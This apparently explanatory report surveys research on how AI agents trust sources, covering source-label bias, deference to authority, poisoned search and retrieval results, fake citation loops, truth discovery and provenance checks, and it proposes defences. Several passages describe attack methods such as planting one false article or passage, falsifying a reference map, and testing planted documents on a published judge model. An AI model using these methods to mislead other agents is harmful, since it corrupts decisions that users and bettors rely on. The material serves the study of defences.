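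Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives option A a 70% chance of being right and B, C and D 10% each. A source that is right 90% of the time then names B. When this source is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. To update, the model multiplies each option's chance by the probability that the source would name B if that option were right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. B gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and A gets 0.7 × 0.033 = 0.023. After rescaling, B is the most likely option, at 75%.

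| Source's accuracy | Chance of A afterwards | Chance of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 75% |
| 50% | 58% | 25% |
| 25% | 70% | 10% |
| 0% | 78% | 0% |

So the model should switch to B when the 90% source supports it, even if B later turns out to be wrong. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so the model should ignore it. Most experiments can't apply this standard exactly, because they don't measure how confident the model was or give the source an accuracy record.

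### Governments, newspapers and repeated posts

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not have learned the answer in training. The team built 7,440 such pairs and attributed the tables to invented government agencies, local newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. They then measured how much each source label changed the probability of an answer, and showed every pair in both orders because the order often affects a model's answer.

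The models generally favoured claims from government agencies most, then those from newspapers, and those from individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured a claim with any source, even a made-up username, over one marked as having no source. A larger circulation or more followers also increased the preference for a source.

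Most of this is reasonable, because a civil registry is a more reliable source for someone's date of birth than a stranger's post, and the models had no other evidence. It is unknown whether the labels changed the answers by the right amount, since an invented registry has no record of accuracy.

The effect of repetition is much harder to defend. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against conflicting social media posts in three ways. When they showed the same user's table twice, the models favoured the repeated claim, shifting an average of 30 percentage points away from the government. When two different users each posted a copy of the table, the shift was 34 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than naming a second user.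 This is backwards, because a second user might have learned the fact independently, while a repeated post adds no new evidence.

Current agents may be less prone to this error. Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed its answers when Chen and colleagues gave it extra copies of a planted page. It is newer than the models Schuster and colleagues tested, and it wrote out its answers. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a one-letter answer without letting the model reason first. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model.

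Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced its effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better. The team trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. When a government agency's claim conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the competing claim came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%. The team acknowledges that deleting duplicates would have worked equally well in this simple setting. Real web pages are harder to deduplicate because they often repeat a claim in different words.

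A model that ranks government sources first will favour them even when they are wrong. Schuster and colleagues note that interest groups can capture institutions. If a model applied this ranking to the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, it would give the page more weight than a newspaper report of medical objections to it.

### Familiar names in news and shopping

Models associate real source names with what they learned in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models by asking them to choose between items with the same content but different source labels. Some of the models' preferences fitted the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers, but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics shop Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics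 and 51% of the time for groceries.

Other results were less sensible. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53% when it gave its X handle. Models also often treated a source differently depending on whether the label gave the year it was established or its equivalent age in years. If the form of a name matters this much, an impostor with a convincing name could benefit.

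Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models had to pick one of three articles on each event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Swapping the names noticeably changed their choices, and they picked right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. The experiment did not test whether the models believed the articles, and the researchers had not added false facts to any of them.

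*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to live web searches. The researchers gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. A separate language model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

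Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The team also compared pairs in which one result met an extra requirement. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that picked just one chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed.

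Reasonable guesswork by the agents may explain some of that contrast. The judge saw only each result's title and a snippet of its content. If a user wanted a kettle under $30 and the snippet omitted the price, the judge could not count that requirement as met, but an agent might fairly guess that a discount shop's kettle would meet it. Song and colleagues did see agents reason that a favoured shop usually has low prices.

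The team got cleaner evidence by swapping the site labels on two equally suitable results while keeping their titles and content the same. In every model and all three domains, a result was selected more often when it carried the favoured label. For products, the increase ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The team tried several remedies:

- Hiding web addresses and site names weakened the preference but did not remove it.
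- Adding the same suitable price to both products cut selection of the favoured shop's product by 3 to 28 points in five models, though all five still chose it more than half the time.
- Telling the agent that a shop's web address has nothing to do with price changed almost nothing.
- Telling it that the avoided shop is usually cheap cut the preference by 7 to 23 points. This only replaces one assumption with another, which may be false.

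The developer can also rebalance the training data. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop supplied the better one 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time even when the products were equally good. When the shop supplied the better product half the time, the models developed no preference. Balanced training also removed an existing preference for Amazon. This suggests how models can come to rely too much on a shop's record, which is useful evidence when a product's details are missing but should count for little when they are available.

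### Experts, accuracy rates and lookup tools

Shapira and colleagues tested whether citing a source can change a model's correct answer to a wrong one. They gave two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible mistake.

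The user's opinion ("I believe the answer is...") swayed the models somewhat, and more than a friend's did, but a professor, a textbook or several agreeing sources swayed them far more often. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers followed the source more often than the user. This makes it hard to explain the behaviour as flattery. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the reply also made little difference to how often they followed the user's mistakes.

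In a second test, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and the models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used the same three rates with other models. Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at 20% stated accuracy and 58.6% at 90%, while a Claude model went from 2.6% to 20.3%. Models should follow a source more often when its stated accuracy is higher, and the worked example above shows why a high rate at 90% need not be a fault. But Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated accuracy at similar rates, which is hard to justify.

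In a third test by Shapira and colleagues, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer, and this was among the most influential sources they tried. For most models, though, a user who reported the tool's answer was nearly as persuasive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in arithmetic. All nine models accepted a wrong number more often after "my calculator showed", which a user can write without having used a calculator, than after "I believe the answer is".

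*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note beginning "According to the verified source" overturned 45 to 88% of initially correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. Deferring to the "verified" label makes sense if the developer's software adds it after a real check, but a model should give it very little weight if it is part of the retrieved text, since whoever wrote the text could have added it.

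Shapira and colleagues also ran a broader comparison, in which half the suggestions were right and corrected a mistake the model had made. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions from users and 98% of those from sources described as trustworthy. Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. If these are simple averages over the two halves, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the wrong answers from sources described as trustworthy, so a falsified textbook would easily mislead it. Opus 5 would then have rejected at least 46% of the right answers from those sources, which means it would often ignore a genuine textbook.

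### A false code in a tool result

In those experiments, the models usually already had an answer of their own. An agent looking up a road closure or an order record often has none. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 5 had none either. The model was asked for the colour code of an item with a meaningless name. It could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain if it had too little information. Bronder placed a code, usually a wrong one, somewhere in the conversation.

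In the first study, on 9 August 2026, the position of the code made a large difference:

| Where the false code appeared | Trials in which the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |

The "assistant" is the model's own side of the conversation, which Bronder wrote in advance. Two further trials with the assistant's statement produced no usable answer. Bronder repeated the main comparison on 13 August and found a smaller difference. The model adopted 7 of 24 false codes from the tool result and none of 24 from the assistant's statement. The drop from 14 to 7 in four days has no known cause and may be chance.

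In a third study, Bronder told the model in advance that two records would follow, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and that it should inspect both. The false code succeeded in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in 60 of 60 when it was in the plain text. It therefore did not need to be in a tool result to succeed, which counts against the explanation that the model trusts tools more than text. The earlier gap between the tool result and the assistant's statement may have arisen because the instructions told the model to retrieve a record, and only the tool result supplied one.

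In this small sample, the model adopted the false code about as often with the "unchecked" marking as without it, even though the marking came with other fields, including a notice that retrieval is not verification. But when the code in the record was right, the model gave it in only 3 of 12 trials with the marking, compared with 11 of 12 without. The warning apparently made the model more reluctant to answer without helping it separate true records from false ones, which isn't surprising, since the warning was the same on both.

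In a separate run before these studies, Bronder gave Opus 5 a tool for checking the code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code, although 96 of the trials contained one. But the conditions were ideal, because the instructions invited the model to check, checking carried no penalty, and the tool always returned the right code. The run also used different instructions from the later studies, so the tool may not explain all of the difference in results. Every final answer matched the tool's, so someone who tampered with the tool would probably have controlled the answers too.

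These results come from one model on one artificial task, with a few dozen trials in most conditions. Bronder points out that adopting the code may be "competent task compliance" rather than gullibility. The model had a record that named the right item and no reason to think it false. A clerk would probably copy the code too, particularly if the instructions said to inspect the record. The results do show that Opus 5 can be easy to mislead when it has no answer of its own, although it mostly kept its own answers against trustworthy sources in the multiple-choice tests. Both responses are consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the same evidence should move a confident model less than an ignorant one.

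### Whether deference to sources is a fault

A defender of these models could say that most of the results show good judgment, because people also trust textbooks more than strangers, and an assistant that ignored its sources would be useless for research.

Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce deference in two small models by setting to zero the 1,000 weights, out of several billion, that seemed to contribute most to following users' mistakes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions on which the model followed the user's mistake fell from 57% to 38%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. But it also accepted correct answers from reliable sources less often. Prompts against flattery had the same side effect in the larger models. Training an agent to reject false entries may therefore also make it more likely to reject true ones.

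But models sometimes defer to a source without good reason. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a hint to four-option questions, saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. They tested three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and asked most questions 500 times to measure how likely each answer was with and without the hint. All three models moved towards the suggested answer. The professor sensibly had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend.

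Guo and colleagues also told Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B how accurate a source was. Both models moved substantially towards the source's answer even when its stated accuracy was zero or 25%, which is chance. By the calculation in the table above, they should have ignored the source at 25% and moved away from its answer at zero. They did move away from an answer when told it was wrong, so they could use negative information when it was stated plainly. Explicit warnings not to trust a source reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. Together with the repetition test, these results are the clearest evidence of excessive trust. But both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may do better. Training can also help, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes two versions of a model of the same size, and the later version checks tool outputs while the earlier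 one mostly defers to them.

An agent that made none of these errors would still be exposed to a falsified reference source. Suppose the delivery agent puts the chance that the East Bridge is closed at 5%, and the map is right about closures 99% of the time. Someone who wants the van to go the long way round then falsifies the map to show the bridge as closed. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now put the chance of a closure at 84%, since 0.05 × 0.99 is about five times 0.95 × 0.01, so it is rational for the agent to send the van the long way round.

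The 99% figure is the weak point because it describes the map's ordinary mistakes, spread over thousands of entries, whereas an insider picks one entry and makes it wrong. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating two errors: misjudging how reliable a source is and failing to use a correct estimate. Learn2Discern also treats overall source ratings as having a core limitation, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. An agent could correctly estimate the map's overall reliability, use that estimate properly, and still be wrong about the bridge because the bridge's entry is false.

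## Checking a claim against several sources

A second source could have kept the delivery agent from wrongly treating the East Bridge as closed. From the map alone, the agent put the chance of a closure at 84%. Suppose it also checks a traffic camera, which shows vans crossing, and that the camera gives the right impression 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a closure falls to 22%, and the agent should send the van over the bridge. If the agent instead checks a second routing service that copies the same map, the chance stays at 84%, because the second report adds no evidence. Cross-source verification, which means comparing a claim with other sources before accepting it, therefore depends on source independence, which means that the sources did not get the claim from each other or from a common origin.

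### From finding sources to acting on them

The agent first looks for other sources that could show whether the claim is true. For the bridge, these might be the highway authority's closure notices, the bus company's list of diversions and the camera. It then traces each source to its origin, and discards any news site that credits the map and any routing service that copies it. Tracing is the hardest part, because many sources don't list where a claim came from. Even when a page cites its source, the same person may have written both, as Stoner did for the 6 Nimmt! title.

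Next, the agent compares the remaining sources and checks that they describe the same thing at the same time. A notice about a closure last week doesn't confirm that there is one today. The agent then acts, waits or asks a person, depending on how much harm each possible mistake would do. For example, it can usually delay the payment on a bet, but it can't hold a van with medicines due at nine for long.

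All of this fails if the check depends on one source. In Bronder's tests, for instance, every answer matched the output of the only checking tool Claude Opus 5 had.

### What a vote among three sources is worth

Suppose three sources report whether the bridge is open, and each has a 2% chance of giving the same false answer. The agent accepts whatever at least two of them report. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong when exactly two sources are wrong or all three are:

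3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184

Suppose an agent checks whether a claim is true against three sources, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and accepts the majority answer. If the sources err independently, the risk of accepting a wrong answer is about 0.12%, a seventeenth of the risk from a single source. If all three copy one original, they are right or wrong together, and the risk stays at 2%. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that they copy, the risk is the average of the two figures, or about 1.1%. Even a 10% chance of copying would raise the risk to 0.31%, more than double the figure for independent sources.

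These figures assume that every source has the same error rate, that independent sources make unrelated mistakes, that either all three copy or none do, and that copying adds no new errors. If only two of the three share an original, that pair always decides the vote, so the risk is 2%, the same as when all three copy.

The 2% error rate also covers only ordinary mistakes. If someone falsifies source A, the vote among independent sources fails whenever at least one of the other two is also wrong, which happens about 4% of the time (1 − 0.98²). Where the table has the other sources copying, they copy from A.

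| Relation between the sources | Vote wrong through ordinary errors | Vote wrong after someone falsifies source A |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.12% | 4% |
| Even chance that B and C copy A | 1.1% | 52% |
| B and C copy A | 2% | 100% |

A stricter agent could act only when all three sources agree. If the sources are independent, ordinary errors would cause a wrong action in about eight of every million checks. But the sources would disagree in 5.9% of cases, so a firm that made ten thousand checks a day would have to hold about 590 of them for a person to review.

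### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Database researchers have long worked on this problem under the name truth discovery. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, wanted to find the true value when many sources disagree and some secretly copy others. Their example lists the employers of five computer scientists according to five sources:

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
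|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Only source 1 is right throughout. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 made an error while copying. A simple vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy because it counts source 3's mistakes three times.

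The method relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake. In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources are right 80% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources would then give the same wrong answer only 0.04% of the time, while a copier and its original would do so 16% of the time. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while a shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by five. Sources 3 and 4 share three mistakes, which makes copying almost certain, while sources 1 and 2 share none.

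To count shared mistakes, though, the program must first identify which answers are wrong, so it starts with rough guesses and repeats the calculation. In each round, it estimates how likely each answer is to be true, uses that to estimate each source's accuracy and the copying between sources, and gives copied votes less weight. In the example, the program first rates source 3 at 53% and source 1 at 52%. By the eleventh round, it rates source 1 at 97% and source 3 at 40%. *Data Fusion* (2015), by the same three researchers, shows how these ratings affect the vote. Sources 1, 2 and 3 each name a different employer for Carey, but source 1's answer has about a 90% chance of being true because of its high rating.

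Dong and colleagues tested ways of combining sources on real data from 877 online bookshops, which listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A simple vote got 71% of the author lists right, weighting shops by accuracy got 79%, and allowing for copying between shops got 83%. Doing both raised the figure to 87%, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement raised it to 89%.

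They also simulated deliberate falsification against 25 honest sources. When the falsifiers copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't change any true value. But when one falsifier was accurate about everything except the target, and the rest copied it only 80% of the time, four were enough to change one value. Changing five values this way took more than 700 falsifiers. An insider at a good reference source is in a similar position to the accurate falsifier, with a long record of true entries and one false one.

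Copy detection also becomes ineffective when sites copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015). If two sources are right 99% of the time and the other assumptions stay the same, each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.008, so a hundred of them roughly double the odds. The first mistake that could reveal copying might be the falsified entry itself, and if every source the program consulted agreed on that entry, the program would have no reason to think it false.

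### Reading each document separately

Truth-discovery programs work on tables, but an agent mostly reads text, often through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer. The model normally reads all the documents together, so one false passage can change how it interprets the others.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. In its isolate-then-aggregate approach, the model answers from each passage separately, and the software then combines the answers. If one of ten passages falsely claims that the bridge is closed, it can affect only one of the ten answers. The designers could therefore calculate the most damage that an attacker who controls a given number of passages could do.

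The guarantee covers a few bad passages, so it offers little protection if a falsified map supplies seven of the ten passages. Schlichtkrull adds that a model may still base its answer on the planted passages, and that false documents from different sites often cluster.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) has since extended the approach to web search. It selects a large group of documents that don't contradict one another, favouring those with better reliability signals, such as a high search rank. For long lists of results, it draws weighted samples of documents and combines the answers. This should help against an obscure page that contradicts several good ones, but probably less against a false entry in a respected registry, because the reliability signals would favour the registry.

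### One false article at the top of the results

These defences have to be built into the agent. In *The Synthetic Web*, Microsoft researchers Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested models without them. They generated four small artificial internets with thousands of linked articles, in which 43% of the sites had low credibility. They wrote 587 questions and removed any that a strong model could answer without searching. Each agent could search and read without limit. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false but plausible article, written for that question, at the top of the first search results.

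| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, one false article on top | Average tool calls, normal | Average tool calls, false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The true articles were still available, but the agents hardly searched any further and stayed highly confident in their wrong answers. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the false article. The task was possible, since people who answered a small sample of the questions scored 98% with normal results and 93% with the false article.

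More searching might not have been enough. In one case, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order. Shah and Ozgur think, possibly correctly, that the models rely too much on whatever comes first. But they always put the false article first, so they can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its presence. Chen and colleagues varied the position of their planted pages, and it hardly mattered for Gemini 3 Flash.

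The agents also had no instruction to look for a second source, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Shah and Ozgur suggest requiring agents to consult several independent sources and having a separate model audit the search. They tested neither suggestion. A rule enforced by software is likely to work better than a request in the prompt, because the agent can't skip it.

### Poisoned results and fake chains of references

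Zhan and colleagues built a test program called POTEMKIN that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. In one experiment, agents judged whether claims were true after retrieving ten passages, some of them false. Across five models, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong with no false passages. The error rate rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three, and 57.9% with five, so an attacker didn't need a majority. These rates exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

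Neutral text in the style of a news agency report misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal academic prose (42.4%) or rumour (36.9%). An altered database entry normally has a neutral tone too.

A second experiment attacked the tracing of sources. The agents followed references through a real network of 9,878 scientific papers, into which Zhan and colleagues had inserted invented papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent that entered the loop could use up its ten permitted tool calls without ever reaching a real origin. The team later repeated both experiments on newer models:

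| Model | Wrong verdicts, five false passages in ten | Runs that entered a fake network | Steps wasted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

The newer models made fewer wrong judgements than the older ones but entered the fake networks about as often. The entry rate makes them look worse than they are, because an agent usually has to open a reference to tell that it is fake. The number of wasted steps is a better measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 wasted far fewer than the other three models.

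Agents may also dismiss good evidence because it is worded cautiously. In a small test, the original five models rejected 14.5% of true claims in cautious language ("results suggest") but only 6.8% of the same claims in confident language. An agent could therefore trust a careless first source over a second one that carefully states its uncertainty.

### Fact-checking as a defence

Schlichtkrull argues that agents should defend themselves as fact-checkers do, because the wording of a claim can't show whether it is honest. In one of his examples, a website offers airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The offer may be generous or a lie, and an agent can only find out by checking other sources.

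His proposed procedure has five steps. The agent chooses which claims are worth checking, since it can't check them all. It then searches for evidence, examines how trustworthy each source is, decides what to believe and explains the decision to the user. He also recommends consulting databases of published fact-checks, because false claims tend to recur. Those databases would help with a common scam but not with a single altered entry that nobody has noticed.

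Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 deceptive documents on subjects such as finance, health and charities, and asked whether to include each one in a summary for the user. On average, the models included about 88% of them. This fell to about 39% when the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the document, to about 15% when it contained a critical description of the source, and to about 5% when it contained both. Larger models were not consistently better at using this added context. Fake charities were the hardest case without it, as almost every model included all of them. In real life, fake charity appeals often follow a disaster so closely that no good evidence exists yet.

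The results probably overstate the protection. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations, so the models didn't have to find them. All 60 documents were deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The more effective remedy, a warning about the source, would also be unavailable for a reputable source with one false entry, because a fair description of that source would be favourable. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 judged only 60 to 65% of real claims correctly, and that attackers can put false material into the evidence these systems use.

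In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) showed how serious that last problem is. They attacked DEFAME and InFact, two systems that break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. They took only claims that the systems had already judged correctly and added false evidence equal to 1% of the genuine documents. This reversed the verdict in 42.4% of cases for DEFAME and 46.0% for InFact.

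Breaking up the claim gave some protection against cruder attacks. Filtering out suspiciously similar documents cut the new attack's success rate to about 26% on both systems. He and colleagues found that the systems' published explanations made the attack more effective. This is a problem for Schlichtkrull's fifth step, because users need those explanations to notice a mistake. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini in the main test, and the results were similar with two other models.

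A fact-checker is useful only when it can reach evidence that the attacker can't alter. Otherwise it adds cost and gives a second opinion based on the same false material.

### Language models as judges of bets

Prediction markets face this problem whenever they settle a bet. *SoK*, a survey of these markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), describes two competing designs from 2014, one in which participants voted on every outcome and another in which chosen arbiters decided. Language models are a newer option for judging outcomes.

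*When prediction markets fail*, from a16z crypto's newsletter, argues for using AI models to settle bets. a16z crypto is the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the industry. Andrew Hall, who wrote the piece, is a Stanford political economist who works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain startups. He proposes that whoever creates a bet should also choose the exact model and prompt that will settle it, and record both on a blockchain before trading starts, so that nobody can change the rules midway or bribe the judge. He argues that a cheat would have to corrupt the model's sources or, long in advance, its training data, and that both are costlier and less certain to work than editing a map.

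Two recent studies help test this proposal. In a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models settle 1,189 past bets from the US prediction market Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. A majority vote of the three models was right 82.93% of the time, and a vote weighted by their confidence 83.43%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the three sources. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

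One reason is that all three models read the same evidence, up to ten documents from a single search. One bet was on whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten documents mentioned it, so all three models answered "No". The models can also interpret evidence in the same way. In another case, they had figures suggesting that a budget bill met the terms of the bet, but all three answered "No" because no document confirmed that the bill had become law.

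Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy in this version was only about 76%. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but the thesis's counts don't support that explanation. The models changed just 88 answers after the exchange, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so most of the drop must have been present beforehand. This version used its own prompts, which may have caused the drop.

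The most practical result is a rule for when to ask a person. Kota suggests settling bets automatically when the three models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. Such agreement covered 47% of the bets and was right 97.87% of the time. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time. The rule is a sensible way to handle unclear evidence, but it doesn't protect against a clear falsehood. On the night of the ISW edit, three models reading the map would probably have agreed, with high confidence, that the intersection was red. Under the rule, the bet would then have paid out without human review.

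In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) studied 259 harder cases, all Polymarket bets that users had disputed and UMA's process had since settled. Five models with web search judged each bet three times and were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed in 78.38% and 71.43%.

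These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. In one disputed bet, on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025, UMA's token holders decided on "No", although the BBC and other outlets had described his outfit as a suit. A judge that also chose "No" would score a point whether or not that was right. Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a bet's rules whether it would end in a dispute. The models were right 40 to 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so they would be little use for finding risky bets in advance.

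Neither study included an altered source, which is the case that matters most for Hall's argument. Hall is right that a fixed model is hard to bribe, but if the rules require it to consult one map, a cheat needs only to edit that map, as before. Publishing the model and prompt could help the cheat, who could privately test planted documents on the same model until one worked. Adding more models wouldn't help if they all relied on the same altered page.

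Hall partly concedes the point, writing that diverse, redundant sources are safer than a single point of failure. Any real gain in security would come from those sources, but a language model can easily read many of them, including news reports that a simple program couldn't interpret. More sources also bring more disagreement. In 2024, bettors had wagered more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and international observers alleged fraud. A model can weigh both positions, but someone still has to decide in advance whether the bet is about the official result or the true one. A judge also needs a way to postpone cases it can't settle yet. Kota reports that UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot can answer "Too Early" when the evidence is insufficient.

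### Facts that only one source knows

Sometimes there is no second source to check. Hall gives the example of a bet on when the US government shutdown of 2025 would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the rules named the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, which didn't show the change until the 13th. Traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Many other sources could confirm when the shutdown ended, but the bet in effect depended on when the agency would update its website, which only the agency knew.

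A designer can avoid that kind of dependence by naming the event itself in the rules. Other facts exist only because an organisation recorded them. If a retailer's order record shows an authorised refund of $899.99, that amount is correct because the retailer decided on it, and no outside observer can measure it. The same is true of a bank balance or the official name of a gulf.

An agent can still look for traces that the fact should have left elsewhere. The customer may have a confirmation email showing the price, and the card company will have a record of the payment. These are useful if they date from the original sale, but an email generated today from the retailer's altered record would repeat the false amount. For a physical event, the agent can look for consequences. If a bridge is closed, queues should be longer at the next crossing and buses should be running late. Such evidence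 is often weak, but an attacker who can edit the map can't easily cause real delays.

If no trace exists, the developer can limit the harm from any one unverified entry. An agent might pay refunds below $50 on the order record alone and hold larger ones for a person to review. It would also need a daily limit, because otherwise an insider could falsify a hundred small records instead of one large one. For the van with the medicines, the safest response may be to phone someone near the bridge.

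## Checking where a record came from and when it changed

When an agent can't find an independent second source, it can still check the record's provenance, meaning where the data came from, who changed it and when. Provenance might show that three hours ago somebody marked the East Bridge as closed, using an account registered yesterday, but it can't show whether the bridge is closed.

### Four questions about a record

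An agent can ask who published a record, whether anyone altered it in transit, who last changed it and when, and what evidence it is based on. These are separate questions, and any of them can have a reassuring answer even if the record is false.

The map that showed the red intersection on the night of the false advance at Myrnohrad was a genuine ISW map. As far as anyone has shown, the Paris airport station sent out its readings exactly as the thermometer took them. Wikipedia's history correctly recorded when the 6 Nimmt! championship was added to the article. The paragraph about the championship cited a source, but Stoner had written that source.

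The CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism does fairly well on all four questions, yet it is misleading. Good provenance rules out some ways a record could be false, such as coming from an impostor's website, but an agent shouldn't treat it as confirmation that the record is true.

### Hashes, signatures and version logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

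Suppose the highway authority publishes a register of bridges. Its software calculates the register's hash and combines it with a secret key that only the authority holds to produce a digital signature. The authority publishes this signature with the register. The delivery agent's software downloads both, recalculates the hash and checks the signature using a second, public key. If anyone altered the register after the authority signed it, the check fails.

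The signature check can still succeed on an outdated file. Someone who controls the connection could send the agent last week's register with its valid signature, hiding a closure announced this morning. An expiry date inside the signed file limits how long an old copy can be used this way. The check also depends on the agent having the authority's real public key and the authority keeping its private key secret.

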